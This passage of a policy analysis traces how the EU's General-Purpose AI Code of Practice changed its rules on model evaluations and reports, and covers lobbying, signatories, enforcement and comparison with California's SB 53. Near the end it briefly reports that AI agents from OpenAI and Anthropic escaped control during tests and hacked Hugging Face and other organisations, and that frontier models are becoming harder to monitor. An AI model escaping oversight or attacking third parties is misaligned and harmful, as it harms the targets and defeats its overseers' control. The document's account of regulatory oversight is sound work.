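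The indicator on uncertainty had neither problem. It is easy to check whether a report gives an error margin for a score, and a target of 100% leaves no room for picking favourable tests. The drafters could have dropped the percentage and kept the requirement, since both 2024 drafts also stated it in ordinary words, but Measure 7.3 of the final code does not list it. Under either draft, the company in the invented hacking test would have had to tell the AI Office how uncertain its score of 55% was. Under the final code, the AI Office would have to argue that error margins are "relevant to understanding" the results.

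The final Measures support the claim that the drafters sharpened the reporting duties in exchange. The March Commitment on Model Reports is short and requires only results and justifications, so any sharpening had to come in the Measures. In December, a company had to report the results of its risk assessment, but the commitment on Model Reports did not list the tests, the scoring or the elicitation as separate items. The July text by Samwald and colleagues lists all three and adds the samples and the account of evaluators' resources.

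This change was a good one for a regulator with the staff to read the evidence. A random sample can reveal a broken test that a company has counted as valid, which a percentage would have hidden. But indicators would have been quicker to check and would have given the AI Office at least a rough way to compare companies.

### Comparability

The 2024 drafts contained several other provisions that would have made companies' results easier to compare:

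- The first draft required results in a "transparent and easily comparable format". The drafters also asked stakeholders what a standard template for compliance documents could look like.
- The second draft called for risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", where possible. In the final code each company defines its own tiers.
- The second draft included portability among the qualities of a rigorous evaluation, meaning that other researchers can easily run the test themselves. The final code keeps the other three qualities (internal validity, external validity and reproducibility) and mentions publicly available interfaces, standards and tools only as possible evidence of reproducibility.

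Portability would have been useful to the AI Office because someone could have run one company's test on another company's model. A reproducible test is not necessarily portable, since one that depends on a company's own software may give the same result every time and still be impossible to run elsewhere.

A common scale for risk tiers was probably too ambitious for 2025. The drafters asked in November whether any standard for such tiers was emerging. There was less reason to drop the comparable format, since companies can report different tests under the same headings.

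### Earlier reports, and reports on unreleased models

The first draft would have given the AI Office reports sooner than the final text, under which a report is not due until the model's launch. Companies would have had to send each report "ahead of the decisions they pertain to", in particular before placing a model on the market. They would also have had to update an unfinished report during training, for example whenever the effective computing power had grown fourfold. On that schedule, a company that started checking at 10^24 operations would have updated its report at 4 × 10^24, 1.6 × 10^25 and 6.4 × 10^25.

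The first draft also required a report for every model with systemic risk that a company *develops*. From December, the duty covered only models placed on the market. Under the second draft, companies still had to document their evidence fully in a Model Report before deploying a model "internally or externally", which suggests that the drafters had not given up on covering internal use. The final code requires the report only for models placed on the market.

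This change matters for cases like the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which one of the two OpenAI models was unreleased. Under the November wording, a signatory would have had to start a report on such a model during training. The AI Office might still not have seen the report before the incident, because the duty to send it depended on a decision about the model. The drafters did not mention the narrower scope when they explained the changes to Model Reports in December. They may have had a legal reason for it, since it is disputed whether the Act covers unreleased models.

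### The same report for executives and the regulator

In one case the drafters explained why they changed a requirement. Sub-Measure 13.8 of the first draft required any report a company sent to the AI Office to be "the same as what is used internally" for the decision. The second draft removed this rule. The drafters wrote that some respondents had called it onerous and warned that it would harm internal decision-making, for example because legal departments might "require strict approval before staff research systemic risks".

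This worry is reasonable, because an engineer who knows that a regulator will read a memo may leave out a half-formed suspicion, and the company then loses a chance to look into it. But without the rule, executives may base decisions on a frank 80-page assessment while the AI Office reads a polished 40-page version.

The drafters replaced the rule with a requirement that companies explain why they decided to release a model. A report had to contain "a clear chain of reasoning" from the evidence to the company's safety claims, and state the conditions under which its conclusions would no longer hold. Measure 7.2 keeps both requirements in different words. The December change therefore weakened one check but also introduced what is now the most demanding part of the report.

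Two smaller requirements from Measure 13 also disappeared. Companies would have had to include the results of an internal review of their findings, or of an external review for more severe risks, and disclose any cost-benefit analysis they used to justify a release. In December, the drafters only encouraged companies to consider a model's benefits, and neither item is in the final list of contents. A company that released a risky model for its expected medical benefits would still have to describe how it made the decision, but it would have to justify the risk itself as acceptable.

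### From published reports to summaries

The first draft required companies to publish their frameworks and reports. They could redact information if publishing it would substantially increase systemic risk, or if it would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The second draft kept this balancing test for commercial secrets in the public version of a Model Report.

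The March draft required publication only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The final text has a similar condition and requires only a summary, from which a company may remove sensitive commercial information without weighing it against the benefit to society. Suppose a company's report shows how often its filters fail against a common jailbreak, and the company considers that figure commercially sensitive. Under the 2024 drafts, it would have had to show that the harm from publishing the figure outweighed the public's interest in knowing it. Under the final text, it has to show only that the figure is sensitive, and perhaps that the public doesn't need it to assess or reduce the risk.

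The drafters had doubts about publication from the start. In November they asked how burdensome publishing would be, given that companies already publish model and system cards, and whether some kinds of transparency might increase systemic risk.

SIIA, a US trade association for the software and information industry, had raised the matter even earlier. In its reply to the AI Office's first consultation, which closed in September 2024, it recommended model cards and warned that overly rigid transparency rules might expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. After the final code came out, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Adobe, welcomed the code's protection of trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). These statements show that the industry wanted this kind of change and liked the result. But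 SIIA's warning was general and came before any draft existed, so it is weak evidence about why the drafters replaced the published report with a summary several months later.

### Weaker ways to find out more

The AI Office also lost two supporting commitments between March and July. In the third draft, companies promised to answer its questions about how they were carrying out the code, "including via further documentation or interviews". The final Measures still provide for documents on request but no longer mention interviews. An interviewer can immediately follow up on a vague answer about, for example, why a team stopped a test early.

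The third draft also had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who give the AI Office information about systemic risks. In the final text, non-retaliation is one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture". EU whistleblower law still protects workers, but the example binds companies less firmly than the earlier commitment, which covered "any worker".

### How "similar models" became "safe reference models"

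The lighter regime for comparable models went through four versions.

A recital in the November 2024 draft said that comprehensive measures were less necessary if a company had good reason to expect its model to have the same high-impact capabilities as models "already safely deployed". A remark in brackets added that knowledge about very similar models might reduce the depth of evaluation needed. The draft had no term for such models and no test for identifying them.

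The December 2024 draft introduced the term "similar models" and defined it strictly. Two models had to match so closely in architecture, training, data, computing power, capabilities, deployment and safeguards that "the majority of AI safety researchers" would expect them to have very similar risk profiles. A company that was unsure whether its model qualified could ask the AI Office. The modest benefit was that the company could evaluate the model in less depth. It could also argue for a less detailed report if the model was well behind the state of the art and much like others on the EU market.

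The Commitments in the March 2025 draft referred to "safe originator models", which a company would take into account when analysing risks. "Originator" suggests that the new model descends from an earlier one. In its comments on the draft, Hugging Face praised the drafters for "avoiding duplication of effort for derived models". A separate commitment waived the outside risk assessment for models that a company could deem "sufficiently safe".

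The July 2025 version renamed the originator a "safe reference model" and the new model a "similarly safe or safer model". The reference model no longer has to be an ancestor of the new model and can come from another company.

The change from "similar" to "similarly safe or safer" let more models qualify. Suppose a company distils a large model into one a tenth of its size. The small model differs from the large one in architecture, training and computing power, so it probably wouldn't have counted as similar under the December draft. Under the July version, those differences don't rule it out unless they make it riskier.

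The benefits also grew. The December draft let a company save some effort on its own tests. Now a company can skip outside tests, six-monthly updates and the public summary if the model meets written conditions. These conditions are easier to check than a guess about what most safety researchers would think, since nobody would have surveyed them about every new model. However, the drafters dropped the suggestion that a company in doubt should ask the AI Office. That would have been useful for borderline cases, such as a long chain of models that each improve slightly.

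The record doesn't show who first proposed the idea. It was in the first draft, so it cannot have come from comments on a draft. But the providers had already contributed at a workshop on 23 October 2024, three weeks before that draft was published, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The drafters listed responses from a provider workshop among their sources. Hugging Face's praise shows only that one company liked the March version.

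### What Microsoft asked for, and what it got

The most detailed request on record is Microsoft's two-page paper *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025). The paper is unsigned, but the *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025) in Germany's Lobbyregister shows that registrant R002153 sent it to the German economy ministry on 10 February 2025. That number belongs to Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, according to the register's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025).

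Five of Microsoft's requests affect evaluations or reports:

| Microsoft's request | Second draft | Final code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the targets for engineering hours | 75% for the highest risk tiers, 33% for lower ones | No targets | Granted |
| Stop six-monthly reports on whether the Framework is adequate and the company follows it | Every six months, according to Microsoft | Assessment every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds | Partly granted |
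| Update Model Reports only after major shifts in a model's risk profile | New risk assessment at least every six months | Updates after material changes, plus six-monthly updates for the most capable models | Partly granted |
| Accept bug bounties and outside research in place of broad access for evaluators after release | Broad access on request, according to Microsoft | Free access for an adequate number of evaluators, whom the company selects | Mostly refused |
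| Limit evaluations to the model, without the systems built on it | Tests that reflect the systems in which people will use the model | Much the same | Refused |

The first row looks like a clear success for Microsoft. It argued that a fixed percentage of hours would lock in current methods and discourage automation, and the percentages were gone a month later.

Only the timing links the two events, though. The drafters had called the indicators preliminary and asked for comments, and they had received 336 replies by the time Microsoft wrote to the ministry. The drafters also removed all the other indicators, including the one on uncertainty, which Microsoft's paper doesn't mention. If the paper influenced them, it may have done so indirectly. The drafters met member states' representatives on the AI Board, so a German official could have passed the argument on. Microsoft may also have replied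 to the drafters' own survey, but the register doesn't show whether either happened.

The second row shows why a match between a company's request and the final text is weak evidence that the company influenced it. The first draft required companies to assess their frameworks once a year. The drafters seem to have changed this to every six months in December, then back to once a year by July. Microsoft got something close to the drafters' original proposal, so its objection may have mattered less than the drafters' own doubts about the six-month interval.

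The final text moved away from Microsoft's position by requiring companies to offer some outside evaluators the version of a released model with the fewest safeguards. Microsoft had argued that even the December wording went "far beyond" current norms, under which companies give selected assessors access under strict conditions. But the final text also lets companies choose the evaluators under criteria they publish, which is closer to those norms than a duty to help anyone who asks.

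### Pressure from other companies and from Parliament

In an open letter, twelve European digital associations called the third draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. They considered its reporting obligations too cumbersome and asked for a "balanced, effective and pragmatic" final text.

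The final chapter has ten Commitments for models with systemic risk, down from 16 in the March draft. The lower number is weak evidence that the drafters reduced the burden in response to the letter, because they merged some Commitments, such as those on documentation and public transparency, and the list of required contents for a Model Report remained long.

Seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act pushed in the other direction. After the third draft, they wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they were alarmed that assessing and mitigating various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary".

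The December draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination as one of five risks that every company had to treat as systemic. If it had stayed on the list, every Model Report would have had to cover discrimination, presumably with test results. The final code has four compulsory risks, and discrimination is not one of them.

The MEPs may have partly reversed the change. In the final code, discrimination, privacy and democratic processes are among the examples that companies must draw on when they look for further risks. Considering them is therefore more than "entirely voluntary", but a company can still decide that none of them is a systemic risk of its model and report no tests for them. Again, the only evidence that the letter influenced the wording is that the letter came first. Microsoft did not ask the drafters in its paper to remove discrimination from the list, so the paper is not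 evidence that the company was behind the original change.

### Who could talk to the drafters

Nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening meeting of the drafting process. Most could comment in writing and in the working groups. From October 2024, model providers could also attend their own workshops, led by the chairs and vice-chairs. When the third draft came out, the Commission announced further workshops for providers and for member states' representatives. It said the chairs also planned to invite civil society organisations and downstream industry to additional workshops.

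Providers therefore had a separate channel before the first draft existed, while in the last round the Commission was still describing extra workshops for civil society as a plan. A practical argument for consulting providers separately is that the code governs how a handful of companies test their models, and outsiders may not know how long a test takes or which records a company keeps. But the same companies had the most to gain from lighter duties, and their technical claims were hard for others to check.

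The access makes influence more likely but does not prove any particular case of it. The drafters attributed the comments that changed their minds only to "some respondents". They did not say whether the people who objected to the rule on identical reports worked for AI companies, law firms or universities. Readers could trace each change to its source if the drafters had published a list of requests with their replies, as some regulators do after a consultation.

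The chairs stressed that they were independent and had no financial interests. They also justified the detailed rules by assuming, from the first draft on, that only a few companies would have duties for systemic risk. They wrote that they might need a more detailed system of tiers, focused on the most dangerous models, if that number grew. This assumption helps explain why the reporting duties remained long despite the complaints. A report that takes several people months to write is a reasonable demand on a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model, but not on hundreds of small developers.

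### Did the drafts go beyond the AI Act?

Microsoft's main legal objection was that the second draft applied to the AI systems that other companies build with models, as well as to the models themselves. A model provider often doesn't know how its customers will use a model. Microsoft wanted the code to leave those uses to the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, and it opposed a requirement to test models for every existing and future use relevant to a risk. It also warned that monitoring customers' systems could threaten privacy and conflict with the requirements of heavily regulated clients.

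The objection is strongest against a provision on companies that only license their models or release them openly. The December draft would have required these companies to use their licence terms to make sure that customers evaluated the model in a realistic system and with the same rigour, but a company that publishes a model's weights may not know who its users are.

The argument that the rules cover models, not systems, is weaker against testing a model with realistic tools. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from the "use" of their models as well as from their development and release, and people use a model through some kind of system. A provider that tested only the bare model could miss much of the risk. For example, a hacking test without a terminal or a web browser would be a poor measure of what criminals could do with the model. The drafters kept this position in the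 final code, where a recital accepts that the chapter concerns models and not systems but states that risk assessments should still include the software around a model, as far as the company can reasonably foresee it.

A second objection was that the drafts required too many specific methods. Article 55 mentions neither outside evaluators nor a Model Report. The Act leaves such detail to codes of practice, so the drafters could add specifics, but it was fair to ask whether each one served the duties in the Act. A target for engineering hours is hard to defend on this basis, while a requirement to describe how a test was scored is much easier to defend, because the AI Office can't judge an evaluation without knowing that.

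Trade associations thought the final text had moved closer to the law. The Business Software Alliance saw "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act". The German association Bitkom, in *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), found the code simpler than the first drafts and closer to the Act's wording, but still warned that risk assessments would be difficult and the bureaucratic burden heavy. Most large developers later signed the code, but Meta refused.

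## Which companies signed, which declined, and what signing changes

In early September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other 14 are ServiceNow, WRITER, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. A 22nd company, xAI, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

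Meta and the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories. The same four were missing in January 2026, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

A company on the list has not necessarily accepted the duties on evaluations. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the Safety and Security chapter is optional for companies that neither develop nor intend to develop a model with systemic risk. If such a company signs the chapter anyway, it should specify which of its models it will apply the chapter to. The list doesn't show which smaller companies have done this.

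### Eight names that disappeared

The list of signatories started with 26 companies on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission listed 28, plus xAI, in April 2026, but only 21 by August 2026. Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta was new.

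The Commission's page gives no reason. There are at least two plausible ones:

- **The companies withdrew.** A signatory may do so at any time. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and a small firm might have wanted to drop commitments that the AI Office was about to start checking.
- **The Commission removed them.** Only providers of general-purpose models, or potential future providers, can sign. The AI Office may have checked the list before enforcement began and found companies that don't develop such models.

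The second explanation fits slightly better, because all eight are little-known firms and no established model developer left at the same time, but this is a guess. The change probably doesn't affect Model Reports, since none of the eight is known for a model near the threshold for systemic risk.

### Which signatories owe Model Reports

The list of signatories doesn't show which companies have models that carry systemic risk. Article 52 of the AI Act provides for a public list of these models, but it is unclear whether the Commission has published one. Outsiders therefore have to work out which companies must submit Model Reports.

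Four companies almost certainly owe reports: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. CSET named an older model from each as above the threshold of 10^25 operations, and all four have since released stronger ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral plausibly owe reports too, but this is less certain. The drafters expected 5 to 15 providers to have duties for systemic risk, so most of the 21 companies on the list probably owe no reports.

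For many language models, the Commission's guidelines accept a simple estimate of training computation: six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of training tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). Two models from companies outside the code show how much the results can differ:

- Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold.
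- DeepSeek trained its V3 model, also from 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold.

Outsiders can do this calculation only if the company publishes both numbers, and the leading developers rarely do. Even the companies may be unsure near the threshold, since the guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%. A company that estimates 9 × 10^24 could have used 1.1 × 10^25.

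A signatory may also have to submit a report even if it has not trained a large model from scratch. If it modifies another company's model with systemic risk so heavily that it becomes the provider of the modified model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities.

### The reasons companies gave

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that Meta would not sign the code. He argued that it created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act.

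Critics had already complained that drafts of the code went beyond the Act. The complaint has some basis on evaluations, since Article 55 doesn't mention random samples or six-monthly updates, but the Act leaves such details to codes of practice.

Legal uncertainty is a weaker reason for not signing. The code has unclear terms, such as "relevant" results, but a company that relies on Article 55 alone has even less guidance. It has to work out for itself what state-of-the-art evaluation means and how much evidence will satisfy the AI Office. Meta may still have preferred interpreting a vague duty to promising to meet a detailed one.

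Although Meta rejected the code of practice, De Biase (2026) reported in August 2026, in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, that it had accepted a separate EU code on the transparency of AI-generated content. That code does not cover testing models for systemic risk.

xAI's objections were to the rest of the code. When it announced its decision in July 2025, it said it supported AI safety, but it called other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation and criticised the copyright rules as an overreach. It must now prove by other means that it complies with the Act on transparency and copyright. For evaluations, though, the partial signature makes no difference, and xAI owes the same Model Reports as Google or OpenAI.

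Google signed with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe, and his concerns included requirements that expose trade secrets. Model Reports are an obvious example, because the AI Office receives them almost unredacted. The confidentiality rules should keep competitors from seeing the reports, but they don't help if someone leaks or steals them.

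OpenAI has presented its participation more positively. Two days before the enforcement powers took effect, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that the company had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code.

### What a company outside the code must show

Refusing to sign doesn't exempt a company from the duties in Article 55, but it changes how the company proves that it meets them. According to the European Commission, a non-signatory must:

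- demonstrate compliance by "other adequate means";
- report the measures it has taken to the AI Office;
- explain how those measures meet its obligations, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the code.

According to the European Commission's guidelines, the AI Office expects "proactive reporting" from all providers of models with systemic risk, whether or not they have signed the code. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not legally binding, so a company could wait to report until asked. It would gain little by waiting, because the AI Office could then send a formal request.

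Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it signed the code, to keep technical documentation that includes testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI, which lists what the documentation must contain, requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including criteria and metrics.

Publishing the model's weights doesn't remove these duties either. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, but not if they carry systemic risk. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, discussed this limit when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026. Meta called it its most capable model so far and had not decided whether to publish its weights, but still planned to publish those of version 1.2. If either model carries systemic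 risk and Meta offers it in the EU, Article 55 applies whether or not Meta publishes the weights.

Anything Meta has told the AI Office about its tests of these models would fall under the same confidentiality rules as a Model Report. Outsiders can't tell from Meta's refusal to sign whether it has filed a thorough explanation, a thin one or none.

### A gap analysis for the hacking test

A gap analysis is useful only if the company offers something of similar value where it departs from the code. Suppose a non-signatory has run a hacking test like the invented one above, and disagrees with three of the code's requirements. It could explain each departure well or badly:

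| What the code requires | Weak explanation | Stronger alternative |
|---|---|---|
| At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | "We withhold samples for security reasons" | AI Office staff may search the logs of all runs on the company's premises |
| Tests by independent external evaluators | "Our own red team is highly qualified" | A government institute repeats the most important tests and sends its results straight to the AI Office |
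| Updated report every six months for the most capable models | "We monitor our models continuously" | The company reruns the test every three months and sends the AI Office the scores |

The AI Office would learn more from access to all the logs than from five samples, which are unlikely to include rare behaviour. The other two alternatives also achieve most of the code's aims. In the weak explanations, the company only asserts that it is trustworthy, which would leave the AI Office with nothing to check.

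Nobody outside the AI Office knows how strict it is about such explanations. The Commission suggests a gap analysis only as an example, so a company could instead organise its explanation around Article 55 and not state which of the code's safeguards are missing.

### More reporting on evaluations, or less?

At the launch of a model, the AI Office is likely to get less from a non-signatory. Later it may get more.

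| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| **Test results** | In the Model Report, normally due by the launch | In the technical documentation, on request, and in whatever explanation the company files |
| **Sample outputs** | At least five per relevant evaluation | No fixed number |
| **External evaluators** | Required, with two exceptions | Not mentioned in Article 55 |
| **Updates** | When something undermines the justification, and every six months for the most capable models, with exemptions | No fixed schedule |
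| **Follow-up by the AI Office** | Focused on whether the company keeps its commitments | Possibly more requests for information and for access to the model |
| **Effect on a fine** | Kept commitments may reduce it | No such reduction |

In its FAQ, the European Commission warns non-signatories about the extra requests for information, reasoning that the AI Office will know less about how they comply and will typically need more detail, including about changes made throughout a model's life. These requests could go beyond what the code requires. For example, the AI Office could ask why a company stopped a test when it did, which Measure 7.3 doesn't expressly require signatories to explain.

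But the AI Office has to spend staff time requesting information from developers outside the code, whereas signatories send a Model Report without being asked. With one large developer outside the code, the office's small evaluation unit probably has time to ask many questions. If five were outside and three of them launched models in the same month, the unit would have to choose which to question, and some results might go unexamined until after an incident.

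For a company that already tests thoroughly and works with outside evaluators, signing looks like the easier option, because a signatory knows in advance roughly what the AI Office wants. A company that does little testing has more to gain by staying out, because it can delay showing how little it has done, though it risks more difficult discussions with the AI Office later.

Signatories can also withdraw from the code. Suppose a company's new model does alarmingly well on a hacking test a week before launch, and the company withdraws to avoid sending a Model Report. It would no longer have to meet the code's deadline or follow its list of contents. But it would still have to reduce the risk under Article 55, and its sudden withdrawal would likely prompt the AI Office to ask for the test results.

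Signatories' right to refuse changes may matter more in the long run. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text. If a new version required error margins or a common reporting format, a company could refuse to sign it. The AI Office therefore has some reason to keep new requirements modest, or to introduce them through guidance on the existing text.

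### The first information requests

The AI Office's supervision was very cooperative until it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, this term means a milder first step that the Commission can follow with a binding decision.

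Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed the requests two days later in an interview for the Euractiv article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the recipients, but said they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission sent no request to some providers because it had already been in close contact with them over the previous months. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

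Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions on Article 55. The full text of these questions does not seem to be public. From Virkkunen's description, the Commission wanted to know:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI systems can steal a model;
- how much access they give external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
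- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The questions about evaluators and outside recommendations closely match what signatories must cover in a Model Report. The AI Office may have asked them because some recipients had not signed the code, because their models were too old to need a report yet, or because it had received Model Reports and found them too vague. The little public information available fits all three explanations, so the requests are not evidence that the reports were poor.

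More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv. The Commission has not disclosed how many companies were questioned about safety.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies publicly known to have received questions about safety. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both after AI systems escaped control and carried out cyberattacks. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the matter an investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had first reviewed documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily and judged them insufficient.

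It isn't clear whether these were new requests or the ones from August. At a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. These are much the same subjects as before.

By late November, the Commission had also asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response, according to a Rapporteur news report that *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* summarised (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If this change was significant, a signatory should already have covered it in its Model Report under Measure 7.5.

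Both companies have signed the code, so signing doesn't prevent close scrutiny. But their cases don't show that signatories are treated more harshly, because the questions followed serious incidents, and the Commission may also have sent confidential requests to companies that haven't signed.

In an open letter described by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for full enforcement of the Act and the code. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. Verification is a sensible priority for evaluations in particular, because repeating a test could show that the original score was wrong, while an information request gets the AI Office another statement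 from the company.

### From a request to a fine

If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and a company that still doesn't respond risks a fine, according to Euractiv. The Commission can also evaluate the model itself or require the company to take specific measures. It can even restrict access to a model, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* when the powers took effect.

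The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a worldwide annual turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones. A company with a turnover of €200 million could therefore be fined up to 7.5% of its turnover, and one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. These limits are the same for signatories and non-signatories.

Under Article 101, the Commission can impose a fine on several grounds, as long as the company acted intentionally or negligently:

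- it infringed the Act, for instance by failing to evaluate a model properly under Article 55;
- it failed to comply with a request for information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- it refused the Commission access to the model for an evaluation;
- it did not carry out measures the Commission had requested.

Failing to follow the code is not on this list. If a signatory supplied four random samples where the code requires five, the Commission would need to show that the company had also infringed the Act, which would be difficult if the rest of the report was good. An infringement would be much easier to show if the company had hidden its worst test results, because it could hardly claim to have assessed the risk properly.

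Suppose a company reports only that its model "solved 5% of hacking tasks" and leaves out the 55% it solved without safeguards. If the AI Office formally requests all the scores and the company repeats only the 5%, the Commission can fine it for the incomplete answer without first settling how much detail Measure 7.3 requires.

The first formal proceedings may be close. On 6 December 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open probes of OpenAI and Anthropic that month over agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, noted that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies in such cases. The dispute matters less for models that the companies already sell in the EU, because the AI Office can ask to see those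 models' evaluations whether or not the Act covers an unreleased model that escaped from a test.

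## How Model Reports compare with system cards and California's transparency reports

The AI Office can demand test results from a company, but the public has to rely on what companies publish. The public documents most similar to a Model Report are system cards and transparency reports. A system card describes a model's tests and safeguards, and developers publish it voluntarily, usually at launch. A California law, SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to publish transparency reports. All three documents may describe the same tests, but with very different amounts of evidence.

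### Who can read a Model Report

Under Measure 7.7 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, unless national security laws that bind the company require them. A company can't redact a passage to protect a trade secret or because a government informally asked it to.

This exception could matter most for nuclear weapons. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that fully studying nuclear weapons development requires a classified setting. If a US company tested its model in such a setting, US secrecy law might prevent it from sending the results to the AI Office, which might then learn only that the test took place.

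In return for this access, the AI Office has to keep the reports confidential. The code's recitals refer to Article 78 of the AI Act, which obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. The Commission may request only the data it strictly needs and must delete them when it no longer needs them. People in the EU can ask for Commission documents under a general law, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

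The confidentiality rules bind the regulator, so the company is free to publish its own report. Measure 7.7 lists "a publicly accessible link" as one way to deliver the report.

### When the public gets a summary

Measure 10.2 requires a company to publish a summarised version of its Model Report "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. The company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective.

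The company itself first decides whether a summary is necessary. It might argue that publication is never necessary because the AI Office already has the full report, but then Measure 10.2 would have no effect. It makes more sense to ask whether anyone outside the AI Office needs the information to assess or reduce a risk:

- If tests show that a model is good at exploiting a common flaw in hospital software, hospitals need to know so that they can fix the flaw.
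- A business that builds an agent on the model needs to know which safeguards it would weaken by adding new tools.
- Independent researchers need to know roughly how the company ran a test before they can look for errors in it.

Publication is harder to justify for a test that the model failed completely and that nobody else could learn from.

Even when a summary is necessary, it can be short. Measure 10.2 doesn't mention test methods, sample outputs or the justification for the launch. It also sets no deadline and doesn't require the company to mark where it removed something. If a summary's section on hacking is only two sentences long, a reader can't tell whether the company did little testing or deleted most of the results.

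### Do companies treat system cards as the summary?

A system card that covers results and safeguards could serve as the public summary, since Measure 10.2 doesn't require a separate document. OpenAI's publications are the clearest available evidence of whether a signatory uses its cards this way, but they are inconclusive.

OpenAI calls its Frontier Governance Framework the "publicly available summary" of its full Framework, but it doesn't describe any document as the public summary of a Model Report. It says only that it documents its results in a Model Report and "also" publishes details in system cards or other reporting. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), a 31 July statement on how its work fits the EU's rules, lists system cards among the practices the company had followed for years. It doesn't mention whether OpenAI had sent the AI Office any Model Reports, or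 whether its system cards were meant to satisfy Measure 10.2.

OpenAI also writes that the California law refers to Model Reports as "Transparency Reports". It probably means that the two reports have similar functions, and that the transparency report, which California requires developers to put on their websites, contains less. If the two were the same document, OpenAI's Model Reports would be public.

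A company that uses a system card as its summary may have to update it later, because Measure 10.2 also covers updates. In the earlier timeline, for example, a card from March would still give a hacking score of 24% after new tools had raised it to 30%. If the public needed to know about the increase, the company would have to revise the card or publish an addition to it.

### Which developers and models SB 53 covers

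SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the main difference from the EU's approach is that California requires developers to disclose information on their websites, while the EU requires them to disclose it to regulators.

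The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in a database of AI legislation, contains two thresholds.

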